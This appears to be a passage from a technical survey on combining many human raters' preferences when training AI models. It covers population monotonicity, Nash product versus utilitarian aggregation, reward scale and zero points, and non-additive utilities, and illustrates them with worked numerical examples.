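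In some games, no scheme for dividing the value can guarantee that a player's share never falls when others join. Andreescu and Šunić cite Sprumont's example of a glove game with four players, two holding left gloves and two holding right gloves, where each matching pair is worth 1. A group with two left gloves and one right glove is worth 1. The player with the right glove could form a pair worth 1 with either of the others, so their shares must add up to at least 1 in both cases. This is possible only if the player with the right glove gets everything. By the same argument, each of the four players gets 1 in some group of three and must keep it when the fourth joins. Their shares would then total at least 4, but the full group is worth only 2.

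Players with the same kind of glove are substitutes. Markets of buyers and sellers also have substitutes, and *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* (2022) contrasts these markets with convex games, where each new player makes the others more valuable.

An extra training dataset usually adds less when there is already a lot of data. Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing*, give an example in which several contributors hold identical data worth 0.5 to a buyer. Having more than one of them adds nothing, so the Shapley value gives a single contributor credit of 0.5 but gives each of ten contributors only 0.05. With diminishing returns of this kind, they note, a contributor's Shapley credit never rises as others join. No other way of dividing the value would avoid losses either, because if two people can each make 0.5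 alone and still make only 0.5 together, at least one must end up with less than they would make alone.

### Gains that can be copied

If the value in the last example is a trained model, nobody needs to lose, because both people can have a full copy. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, define a game in which each member of a group may receive anything up to the group's whole value. In the classical game, the members' shares add up to that value. If more data never make the model worse and everyone gets a full copy, every existing member is at least as well off when someone joins.

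Many proposals still give some members a weaker model to reward those who contributed more. Filter and colleagues want any two members to benefit equally from each other's presence, which they call balanced reciprocity. They prove that exactly one rule meets this condition, gives at least one member the full value, and gives outsiders only what they can make alone. Their four-player example shows what happens when player 1 joins the other three.

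| | Best model available | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 2, 3 and 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| All four | 9 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

When player 1 joins, player 2 falls from 7 to 5, although the best model is as good as before. Without player 2, the original group would have dropped from 9 to 6. With player 1, the group can lose player 2 and still reach 9, so player 2 has less bargaining power. Player 3 gains when player 1 joins, so the rule fails population monotonicity even though there is nothing scarce to divide.

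A second paper lets the designer choose how much to withhold. In Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, member i receives

(φ_i / φ_max)^ρ · v

where v is the value of the full model, φ_i is the member's credit and φ_max is the highest credit in the group. The formula comes from earlier work by Sim and colleagues. If ρ is 0, everybody gets the full model, and if it is 1, quality is proportional to credit. Suppose three members have credits of 1, 2 and 3 and the full model is worth 6. They receive 6 each when ρ is 0, about 3.5, 4.9 and 6 when it is 0.5, and 2, 4 and 6 when it is 1. The total falls from 18 to 12, and none of the lost quality goes to anyone else.

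Withholding model quality may make sense for companies or archives that would otherwise contribute little and wait for the others' data, but it makes less sense for paid raters, whose reward is their wage. The bigger problem for raters is that these games give each group a single value, as if all its members agreed on what makes a model good. When they disagree, a full copy of a model trained to suit the average may be worth less to an incumbent than a weaker model trained on fewer people.

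### Shared features and personal rewards

A developer can use everyone's labels without giving everyone the same estimate. In the example with two groups, the incumbents' estimate could be a weighted average of the two groups' reports, with the weight on the newcomers' reports set to

(s²/m) / (s²/m + s²/n + d²)

This choice minimizes the incumbents' error. With s = 1, d = 0.1 and 100 raters in each group, the weight is one third and the error is 6.7 thousandths, compared with 7.5 for plain pooling and 10 for separate estimates. With 10,000 raters in each group, the weight is about 1% and the error is 0.099 thousandths, compared with 0.1 for separate estimates. The gain shrinks as the groups grow but never becomes a loss, because the incumbents could always set the weight to zero.

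Donahue and Kleinberg prove a general version of this. They compare two kinds of personalisation. In one, each player mixes their own model with a single shared average. In the other, each player chooses a separate weight for every other player's model. Their example has three players with 30 samples each and one with 300.

| Arrangement | Error of each small player | Error of the large player |
|---|---|---|
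| All separate | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Three small players together | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four, mixing with one shared average | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All four, separate weights | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

Everyone does better in the full group than alone. But with one shared average, the small players would rather keep the large player out, because its samples make up 77% of that average. With separate weights, the full group is best for every player, and Donahue and Kleinberg prove that this always holds if the weights are optimal. Their result is about expected error. The optimal weights depend on how noisy the data are and how much the players differ, so a developer who underestimates the differences will give newcomers too much weight, which can hurt incumbents.

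Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply a similar idea to reward models. As in the method of Zhong and colleagues, raters share a short list of features and each has personal weights on them. Here a network ψ learns the features, which need not depend linearly on known ones, and rater i's reward is

r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y)

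where θ_i is that rater's own list of weights. As before, a larger pool helps the developer to learn ψ but not θ_i, and the raters have to be diverse enough to cover every feature. A thousand newcomers who care only about accuracy would teach the developer little about the features that matter to an incumbent who cares about tone.

When a new person arrives, Park and colleagues keep ψ fixed and estimate only that person's weights, which is ten numbers if ψ has ten features. Existing raters' rewards don't change, so they neither lose nor gain from the newcomer's labels. Retraining ψ on the larger pool would let existing raters benefit too, but the new features might suit some of them less well. A developer could keep ψ fixed when adding newcomers and retrain it occasionally, testing each new version on held-out comparisons from every existing rater before adopting it.

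*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea inside a large model. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each of its large weight matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 8 contain 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in the full matrix. If all raters share one of the thin matrices, each rater needs only 8,000 numbers of their own. The paper proves that sharing this matrix reduces the number of comparisons needed, without assuming that rewards are linear in some set of features.

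If raters have too few labels even for this, Park and colleagues group them instead, which brings back the trade-off in the condition on d². A larger group's reward is less noisy but fits each member less well, and placing a newcomer in the wrong group can make the reward worse for everyone in it.

Personal rewards give a developer better estimates of what raters want, but combining those rewards into one policy with the Nash product still requires compromise. To avoid compromising, the developer has to train a separate policy for each rater or group, as Park and colleagues do. A newcomer who likes blunt answers can then get them without making anyone else's blunter. This works for tone or length, where one person's answers hardly affect anyone else. Separate policies don't settle whether a model should explain how to get into a locked house, because the people with the most at stake may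 not be the ones asking. The developer needs one answer for everyone, and a newcomer's opinion will again help some existing raters and hurt others.

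## Ratings with no upper limit and no natural zero

How much a new rater changes a shared model depends partly on the numbers used to represent their preferences. Most of the examples so far used utilities between 0 and 1, where 0 meant that the rater got nothing from a response. But a reward model can output any number, positive or negative, and a rater's choices don't show which score should count as zero.

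### Scale and zero point

Suppose raters 1 and 2 value response A at 1 and B at 0, while rater 3 values B at 1 and A at 0. The utilitarian rule always picks A, which totals 2 against 1. If rater 3 scores out of 100 instead, B totals 100 and wins. B would still win if 99 raters scoring out of 1 wanted A. Rater 3 may be honest and just use larger numbers than the others.

Maximizing the Nash product means choosing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third on either scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds the same contrast in games between self-interested players. Rescaling one player's utility changes the measured inefficiency of the players' choices under the utilitarian sum, but not under the Nash measure. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this scale invariance as a practical advantage because developers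 don't have to tune the relative sizes of different rewards.

Zhong and colleagues call a rule independent of individual scales if multiplying one rater's utilities by a positive constant never changes its choice, and independent of individual zeros if adding a constant to those utilities never does. In the family that runs from the utilitarian to the egalitarian rule, only the Nash product is independent of scales and only the utilitarian rule is independent of zeros, so shifting a rater's zero point can change the Nash product's choice.

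### What an added constant does

Take the same three raters, all scoring from 0 to 1, and add a constant c to every utility. If the model gives B with probability p, raters 1 and 2 each have 1 − p + c and rater 3 has p + c. The Nash product rule maximises

2 · log(1 − p + c) + log(p + c)

Raising p slightly gains 1/(p + c) and costs 2/(1 − p + c). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

p = (1 − c) / 3

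| Constant added to every utility | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 46.7% |
| −0.2 | 40% |
| 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% |
| 1 or more | 0% |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. As c falls towards −0.5, B's probability approaches one half, which is the egalitarian choice. When c is 1 or more, the rule makes the utilitarian choice. When c is below −0.5, no policy leaves all three raters above zero.

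The constant c also changes the effect of new raters. If a raters want only A and b want only B, with a larger than b, B's probability is (b − c(a − b))/(a + b) until it reaches zero at c = b/(a − b). Suppose c is 0.5, two raters want A and one wants B. If another rater who wants A joins, B's probability falls from a sixth to zero, whereas without the constant it would fall from a third to a quarter. With 99 raters for A and one for B, a constant of about 0.01 is enough to reduce B's probability to zero.

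Large constants always push the rule towards the utilitarian one. For two raters,

(u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) = u₁u₂ + c(u₁ + u₂) + c²

The last term is the same for every policy, and as c grows, the sum in the middle outweighs the product. Policies P, Q and R from the first section gave two raters utilities of (6, 1), (4, 2) and (2.5, 2.5). Without a constant the rule chooses Q, but once c exceeds 2 it chooses P, which has the largest sum. The same happens in larger pools, because log(u + c) equals log c + log(1 + u/c), and the second part is close to u/c when c is large. The log c terms don't depend on the policy, so the rule ends up comparing sums of utilities.

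### What comparisons can measure

The Nash product requires rewards to have a zero point but not a particular scale. Comparisons supply only the scale, because Bradley–Terry fitting uses only differences in reward. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains that the fit therefore needs an extra constraint to determine the rewards, such as making them average zero. This constraint is a statistical convenience and doesn't identify which responses a rater finds worthless.

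The scale of a rater's rewards comes from the noise in their choices. A rater who picks one answer over another 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.9 between them, while a rater who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1. A sum of these rewards counts the more consistent rater's preference about three times as much, but that rater may just read more carefully, without caring more. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that, without further assumptions, comparisons cannot separate a rater's values from their attention and habits. The gaps also depend on the assumed noise. Halpern and colleagues note that the sigmoid curve corresponds to one pattern of noise. With normally distributed noise, the same choices would give gaps of 1.64 and 0.61.

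These ratings give the utilitarian rule the kind of information it needs, although their scale is questionable. A developer who wants to use the Nash product has to get a zero point from another source.

### How published methods choose a zero

Zhong and colleagues set the zero by adding a constant to every reward, and their guarantees hold only for the constant they choose. In their simulation, taking turns between the groups' favourites had a higher Nash product than always giving group 1's favourite. Adding another 20 to every utility would reverse that order without changing the probability of any comparison outcome.

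The bandit method of Ahmed and Ghasemi sets its zero relative to each rater's favourite option, so an option that never beats the favourite scores 0. But the scores then depend on the scale of the rewards again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an option whose reward is 1 below the favourite's scores 0.54. If the rater were twice as consistent, the gap would be 2 and the score would be 0.24.

Other methods measure gains from a baseline. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) subtracts each participant's average utility over all the options. For the three raters above, that average is 0.5, so a policy benefits everyone only if it gives A more than half the time and B more than half the time, which is impossible. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which trains one model on several objectives, first lets the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium. It then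 uses each objective's equilibrium result as that objective's zero, and defines the product only where every objective has improved.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use Nash welfare to select and compare AI agents that learn to cooperate in three games. Their measure is

exp( average over agents of log(1 + max(R + c, 0)) ) − 1

where R is an agent's average return per episode. The constant c is 5 in a game called Escape Room and 0 in the other two. In Escape Room, agents pay 1 to pull a lever, and if enough of them pull at once, those standing at the door earn 10. An agent who pulled on all five steps of an episode would finish with −5, which is presumably why the constant is 5.

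That choice affects how much inequality lowers the measure. With five agents, the best total is 17: two agents earn 10 each and the three who pull the lever lose 1 each. If the same agents always pull the lever, the measure is 7.0, compared with 8.4 if everyone takes turns and averages 3.4. With c at 0, these figures would be 1.6 and 3.4. The unequal arrangement therefore scores 83% as high as the equal one with the constant, and 47% as high without it.

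### Vetoes and negative utilities

When the model must give one fixed answer, a rater whose utility for an answer is near zero can override everyone else. Suppose nine raters value A at 1 and B at 0.5, while a tenth values B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The product of the utilities is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, for B, and for A it equals the tenth rater's utility. The rule therefore picks B if the tenth rater values A at 0.001, and A if they value it at 0.003. No rating scale could reliably measure that difference. If the model can mix its answers, the rule gives A about 80% of the time in both cases, so randomising removes most of the tenth rater's power to override the others.

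*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) studies decisions that can't be mixed. Its example, adapted to a model, has ten prompts, each with a plain and a detailed answer, and utilities add up over prompts. Ten raters each care about a different prompt and value the plain answer there at 1. Ten others value the detailed answer at 1 on every prompt and the plain one at 0.1. Maximizing the Nash product gives the plain answer every time, because a detailed answer on any prompt would leave one rater with nothing. Every rater then gets a total of 1, although the ten who like detail would get 10 each if every answer were detailed.

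To soften the effect of zeros, the paper adds a constant to each rater's utility before taking the logarithm. With a constant of 1, the rule picks the detailed answer on all ten prompts, and the other ten raters get nothing. Fain and colleagues consider this fairer because the raters who lose out could not agree on what they wanted and would each have got at most 1 anyway. They prove that, for problems like this one, no group could use its proportional share of influence to make every member better off by more than 2. But they also show that no fixed constant works well when options have different costs and must fit a budget.

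Adding a constant also makes the result depend on each rater's scale again, unless the developer first puts the raters on a common scale. In the pool with two raters for A and one for B, a constant of 0.5 gives B a probability of 1/6. If rater 3 scores out of 100 and the constant stays at 0.5, B's probability rises to almost 1/2, because the constant is now negligible relative to rater 3's scores but still large relative to the others'. Fain and colleagues avoid this by scaling every person's highest utility for a single item to 1. *Approximations for Allocating Indivisible Items with Concave-Additive Valuations* (2021) does the same, and treats the constant as a starting utility that each person already has, in proportion to their own maximum.

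Negative utilities are a worse problem than zeros, because the product can then rank a bad outcome above a good one. Two raters at −3 and −4 have a product of 12, which is higher than the 10 from raters at 2 and 5. With three raters below zero, the product is negative again. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by replacing negative values with zero, but that treats all losses alike. In one of their games, a hit from another agent's beam reduces an agent's reward by 50, and an agent that ends with −500 counts the same as one that ends with −10. They also add 1 inside the logarithm, which keeps a single zero from making the whole product zero. In another game, the most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing. The group's Nash welfare was 70, compared with an average of about 300 per agent.

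### Rewards that grow without limit

If for every response there is another that a rater scores higher, no best policy exists. A policy's average score can also be infinite. Suppose a policy gives responses 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and a rater scores them 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each response adds 1 to the average (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the average is infinite. A policy that uses this lottery only 1% of the time also has an infinite average for that rater. If the other raters' averages are positive, the sum and the product of all the raters' averages are infinite for every such policy. Both rules therefore rank using the lottery 1% of the time and 99% of the time equally, however much the other raters care about the difference.

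Capping the scores makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the cap. The lottery averages 11 with a cap of 1,024 and 21 with a cap of 1,048,576.

Training can break down even when the average reward is finite. Suppose the starting model gives response k with probability 1/2^k and its reward is k, for an average of 2. The ideal policy multiplies each probability by e^(βk). Once β is above about 0.69, these products grow with k, so they can't be rescaled to sum to 1. A real language model has a length limit and finitely many possible responses, so an ideal policy exists. But it would put most of its weight on the highest-scoring responses, which in this example are the rarest and the least likely to have been rated.

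Infinite rewards can also come from ordinary comparisons. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. The best-fitting probability of a win is 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two players' ratings. The best-fitting rewards are finite only if every group of answers has both won and lost at least once against answers outside it.

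Pooled data often meet this condition because raters disagree. One newcomer who votes against a 5–0 majority reduces the fitted gap from infinity to log 5, or about 1.6. But the Nash product needs a separate reward for each rater, and the data from a rater who always chooses consistently fail the condition because their favourite never loses. The rewards therefore diverge for the raters with the clearest preferences. Stopping the fitting early keeps these rewards finite, but their size then depends on when the developer stopped.

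One of Glickman's remedies gives each answer a small fraction of an extra win and an extra loss against every other answer. The developer can choose the fraction by deciding what chance of winning next time a single win should imply. For a 75% chance, the fraction is 0.5 and a 5–0 record gives a rating gap of 2.4. For a 99% chance, the fraction is about 0.01 and the gap is 6.2. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a similar use of prior assumptions in Bayesian methods. With either method, the assumption strongly affects the ratings when a rater has given only a few labels.

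Glickman's other remedy compares every answer with an imaginary opponent, the phantom player, whose strength is fixed at 0. If A beats B 5–0 and each also has half a win and half a loss against the phantom, A gets a reward of about 1.4 and B about −1.4. This sets a zero point in the middle of the answers the rater saw, so about half of them have negative rewards, which makes this zero unsuitable for the Nash product.

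### Four ways to tame a newcomer's scores

Suppose two existing raters each value response A at 10, B at 0 and C at 6. A new rater joins who values A at 0, B at 1,000 and C at 100. The table shows what each rule does if the developer adjusts everyone's scores in the same way. The last row measures gains over a starting model that gives the three responses equally often.

| Adjustment | Newcomer's scores for A, B, C | Utilitarian rule | Nash product |
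|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1,000, 100 | B | A 67%, B 33% |
| Cap at 10 | 0, 10, 10 | C | A 17%, C 83% |
| Divide by own range | 0, 1, 0.1 | A | A 67%, B 33% |
| Ranks | 0, 2, 1 | A | Tie, including A 67%, B 33% |
| Gain over starting model | −367, 633, −267 | B | A 60%, B 40% |

**Capping** stops the newcomer from dictating the utilitarian choice, but it also hides the difference between B and C. Under the Nash product, this lowers the newcomer's true utility from 333 to 83 and helps nobody, since the incumbents get 6.67 with or without the cap. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) assumes that every voter's scores have an unknown scale and an unknown shift, and caps each voter's influence on the result instead of their scores. The paper finds a tension between limiting influence and respecting unanimity. For example, if each rater can move each response's score by at most 0.1, it takes at least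 five raters who agree to produce a gap of 1 between two responses, by raising one score and lowering the other.

**Dividing by each rater's range**, after subtracting their lowest score, removes the advantage a newcomer gets from using large numbers. It also erases real differences in how much people care, so a newcomer who scores two answers 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as someone for whom the choice is urgent. The result depends on the worst answer in the list. In the pool with two raters for A and one for B, suppose the developer adds a response D that all three value at −1. Subtracting the lowest score now adds 1 to every utility for A and B, and dividing by the new range doesn't undo that. B's probability under the Nash product falls from a third to zero, as it would be under the utilitarian rule, even though the model never gives D.

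**Ranks** limit the newcomer to one ballot, whatever numbers they use, and never diverge, but they discard the size of every gap between ratings. If the newcomer valued C at 990 instead of 100, dividing by the range would make C the utilitarian choice, with 2.19 against 2 for A. A would still win under ranks, because the newcomer's order hasn't changed.

**Measuring gains over a reference policy** fits comparison data best. Adding 10 to all of a rater's rewards also adds 10 to the value of the reference policy, so the unknown constant cancels. Zhong and colleagues call this version, in which every rater must end up above their baseline, the Nash bargaining solution. The newcomer's scale doesn't affect which policy maximizes the Nash product, but their baseline does. If the starting model gave A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the newcomer would get B only 12% of the time, compared with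 40% when the starting model is evenly split. If the baseline were the incumbents' own policy, which always gives A, the newcomer's arrival couldn't make any incumbent worse off. But every other policy would, so the newcomer's ratings would change nothing.

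## Judgements that do not add up

Even with a sensible scale and a known zero, a developer has to turn a rater's scores for single answers into a value for a whole model. Developers usually add or average the scores. This assumes additive utility, which means that the value of each part of an outcome does not depend on the other parts.

### Three places where the sum can go wrong

People can prefer a mix of responses to one prompt over any single response, but an average score can't reflect this because it is never higher than the score of the best response. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story every night and values a dragon story at 1 and a pirate story at 0.9. The policy with the highest average tells the dragon story every night, but the parent would rather alternate.

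Developers also add scores across prompts. A medical chatbot that answers nine questions well and recommends a dangerous dose on the tenth scores 9 out of 10, though one such answer can be reason enough to stop using it.

The same happens across the steps of a long task. An agent that files a thousand documents correctly and then deletes the folder loses one point out of 1,001 if every step counts equally. When the value of one step depends on the others, that also changes how a model should divide its behaviour between raters. Suppose two raters want a ten-step programming job done in different styles. If each step counts separately, a model that picks a style at random at every step gives each rater half of what they want on average. If a program in mixed styles is useless to both, each rater gets what they want once in 1,024 jobs. A model that picks one style at the start and keeps it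 would satisfy each rater half the time.

### A trade between two prompts

Suppose two raters want opposite answers to each of two prompts, X and Y. Rater 1 values getting their answer at 9 on X and 1 on Y, and rater 2 values it at 1 on X and 9 on Y. If the model gives each answer half the time, each rater gets 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 on average. If it gives rater 1's answer on X and rater 2's on Y, each gets 9. This trade scores higher than the even split under the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash product rules.

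Suppose each rater judges the model by the prompt where it serves them worse. The even split gives each rater their preferred answer half the time on both prompts, for a utility of 0.5. The trade never gives them their preferred answer on one of the prompts, for a utility of 0, so the even split is now the better policy.

Many raters will fall between these extremes. The table includes a kind of rater whose utility is the product of the probabilities of getting their answer on the two prompts, raised to the powers 0.9 and 0.1 to reflect how much each prompt matters. It shows the policy that maximizes the Nash product for the original pair, and what happens when a third rater with rater 1's tastes joins. Utilities are fractions of each rater's maximum.

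| How raters combine prompts | Rater 1's answer on X, Y | Utility of each | With newcomer: rater 1's answer on X, Y | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 100%, 0% | 0.90 | 100%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weighted product | 90%, 10% | 0.72 | 95%, 18% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Worst prompt | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 67%, 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

How much rater 2 loses when the same newcomer joins depends on how raters combine their judgements across prompts. Rater 2 loses nothing if utilities are additive, a third of their utility if raters judge by the worst prompt, and about a seventh in an intermediate case. With additive utilities, both sides gain so much by trading influence on one prompt for influence on the other that the policy moves only when a tenth rater with rater 1's tastes joins. Raters who judge by the worst prompt cannot gain from this trade, so every new vote shifts the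 policy on both prompts.

A developer cannot work out which row applies from labels on single answers, because all three kinds of rater could give identical labels on X and on Y. The developer could find out by asking rater 1 to choose between a model that always gives their answer on X and never on Y, and one that gives it half the time on both. A rater who adds would take the first model, and one who judges by the worst prompt would take the second.

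### How much one newcomer can cost an incumbent

Some of the Nash product's guarantees do not need additive utilities. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study a shared mix in which each person's utility only has to be concave. This means that a blend of two policies is worth at least the corresponding average of their separate values. All the raters in the table have concave utilities, and so does the parent who wants both kinds of story. The Nash product still gives everyone a utility above zero and still satisfies the core, so no group could do better with its proportional share of influence. The optimality condition also survives in this form: if π is the Nash policy for n raters, then for any other policy σ

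Σ u_i(σ) / u_i(π) ≤ n

This limits how much a newcomer can reduce the incumbents' utilities. Let π be the policy after the newcomer joins and σ the policy before. Each rater's ratio is their utility under σ divided by their utility under π. The newcomer's ratio is not negative, so the ratios of the n − 1 incumbents add up to at most n. Their product is then at most (n/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which is below e, or about 2.72. The product of the incumbents' utilities is therefore at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its old value. With 100 incumbents, their geometric mean falls by at most 1%.

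One incumbent can lose much more than that, but this loss is also limited. Suppose one incumbent's utility falls to a fraction a of what it was. The old policy was the best one for the old pool, so the incumbents' ratios of new to old utility add up to at most n − 1. The ratios for the other n − 2 incumbents therefore add up to at most n − 2 + (1 − a). Since 1/r is at least 2 − r for any positive r, their ratios of old to new utility add up to at least n − 2 − (1 − a). The old-to-new ratios for the whole new pool add up to at most n, so the first incumbent's ratio, 1/a, is at most 3 − a. This requires a to be at least 0.38. A single newcomer can therefore reduce an incumbent's utility by at most 62%, although a series of newcomers can take away nearly all of it.

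*Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) also shows two results for raters who judge a mix by its smallest ratio of actual to ideal share across the options. The mix that maximizes the Nash product changes continuously with the raters' ideals, so a small shift in opinion cannot cause a jump in the mix. And no efficient mix gives an option more than the largest share any rater wants for it.

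The ten-step programming job falls outside this theory because the raters' utilities are not concave. When a mixed program is useless, blending two styles at every step is worth far less than the average of the two pure policies. The core guarantee also fails, because the best step-by-step blend gives each rater about 0.001, while either would get 0.5 from having their own style half the time and nothing otherwise.

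### Pieces that are worth more together

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved that the Nash product is population-monotonic in cake-cutting, but this does not hold if people can use only a single unbroken piece. In *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017), they proved that no rule in that setting can be efficient, population-monotonic and proportional, meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole.

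One example is enough for the proof. Three people share a room for seven hours, and each can use only one continuous stretch. The table shows what each hour is worth to each person.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Alice, Bob and Carl each value the whole day at 7, so each must get at least 7/3, about 2.33. Bob gets hour 6, the only one he wants. If Carl's stretch came before Bob's, Carl would need hours 2 to 4 to reach 2.33, and Alice would be left with a single hour worth 2, which is too little. So Carl must take hour 7, worth 3 to him, and for the division to be efficient, Alice must get hours 1 to 5, worth 7 to her.

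If Bob leaves, each of the two remaining people must get at least 3.5, so hour 7 alone is no longer enough for Carl. He could reach 3.5 with hours 2 to 4, but that would again leave Alice with only 2. His stretch must therefore run from some point in hour 4 to the end of the day, which takes hour 5 from Alice and leaves her with at most 5. Alice loses at least 2 when Bob leaves, while Carl gains. Conversely, Bob's arrival helps Alice because his hour lies between her share and Carl's.

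The split with the highest Nash product can even fail to be proportional here. Suppose Alice values each of six hours at 2, and Bob values them at 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The only proportional split gives each person three hours worth 6 to them, for a product of 36. Giving Bob four hours worth 10 and Alice two hours worth 4 raises the product to 40, but Alice gets only a third of what the whole day is worth to her.

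One remedy, based on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is to give everyone the largest possible equal fraction of the value they place on the whole. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that this rule is proportional and population-monotonic. In the example with three people, each gets 3 while Bob is there, and Alice and Carl each get 5 once he has left. But the rule is wasteful, because Alice gets 3 instead of 7 while Bob is there, even though nobody else has any use for the hours she gives up.

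Trouble can also arise when each person can use only one item, as in an example from *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019). Under a rule that puts the worst-off first, a third person's arrival raises one of the original two people from 9 to 9.5 and lowers the other from 9 to 8.5. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1992 that the Shapley value avoids this in the same setting.

### Prompts as indivisible items

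Most research on the Nash product without additivity is about dividing indivisible items, such as houses or paintings. Training resembles this only when the model must give one fixed answer to each prompt and each group of raters likes only its own answer. Choosing a policy then means awarding each prompt to one group. If two groups like the same answer, both benefit from it, so the comparison no longer holds.

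In the special case, additivity would mean that a group's tenth cooking prompt is worth as much as its first. Under submodular values, an extra item adds less the more a group already has. Subadditivity is a weaker condition, requiring only that two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values.

A standard test of fairness, envy-freeness up to one item, requires that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once some single item is removed from it. With additive values, the division with the largest Nash product always passes this test and is also efficient. With submodular values, there may be no efficient division that passes. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) settled this open question with a counterexample of two people and eight items.

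There are three items of one type and five of another. Only divisions that give each person four items pass the fairness test, and an uneven division beats every one of them. One fair division gives the two people values of 3.50 and 3.83, while an unfair one gives them 3.67 and 4.00. In every fair division, both could gain at least 4%. The problem can arise even between people with almost the same tastes. If their values are identical, a fair and efficient division always exists, but Mackenzie and Suzuki found a case where none exists after two items swap roles in one person's values.

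A fair division need not be very wasteful, though. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of everyone's values, and Barman and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* that some fair division always reaches at least half of its maximum. For two people the guarantee rises to 71%, which Mackenzie and Suzuki proved is the best possible. The guarantee disappears if items are worth more together than apart, because the best division can then have arbitrarily many times the Nash welfare of every fair one.

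Good divisions also get harder to compute as values become less additive. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 2 always reaches at least half of the best possible Nash welfare.

| Values | Best known approximation factor |
|---|---|
| Additive | Just under 1.45 |
| Submodular | 3.56 |
| Subadditive, equal weights | A constant |
| Subadditive, unequal weights | Up to a constant times √n |

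*A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) gives the additive figure, and *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the last row. Dobzinski and colleagues first proved that a constant exists for equal weights, but theirs was about 375,000, so their result shows what is possible in principle. When items complement each other, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, according to *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025).

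Weights matter if a developer treats groups as the parties and weights them by size. In the subadditive case, Chen and colleagues' factor grows as the weights become less equal. With 100 groups, it is 2.2 times the equal-weight constant if one group has half the weight and the others share the rest evenly, and 9.5 times that constant if one group has 99% of the weight. For submodular values, the factor of 3.56 holds for any weights.

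The guarantee also depends on which questions the algorithm can ask. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) shows that an algorithm that can only ask what a given bundle is worth cannot guarantee an approximation factor much better than one proportional to the number of people. The constant factors for subadditive values require asking a harder question, which bundle a person would buy at given prices. Raters who score one bundle at a time would not provide that information.

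### Scores for whole episodes

In a long task, a developer can avoid adding up scores for individual steps by asking raters to judge the whole episode, meaning everything the agent did from start to finish. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that this is also cheaper, since raters do not have to label every step. But many training methods then assume that the rater's overall score is the sum of hidden scores for each step, and try to recover those hidden scores.

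*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the hidden scores are independent. A rater who watches a video of a robot remembers the beginning while judging the end, and psychologists have found that the most intense moment and the last one weigh heavily in such judgements. The reward model therefore has a memory that it updates at every step, and each step's reward depends on both that memory and the step itself.

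The experiments used five simulated tasks. In one, treasure is worth nothing unless the agent picks up a key before entering the treasure zone, and the agent's position alone does not show whether it has the key. A model without memory predicted the scores of whole episodes with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best overall design with memory. Agents trained on the rewards from that design came close to agents trained on the true rewards, and did better than them on two tasks. On most measures, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the design did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. However, all the labels came from a formula, so the experiments do not show that human judgements follow this pattern.

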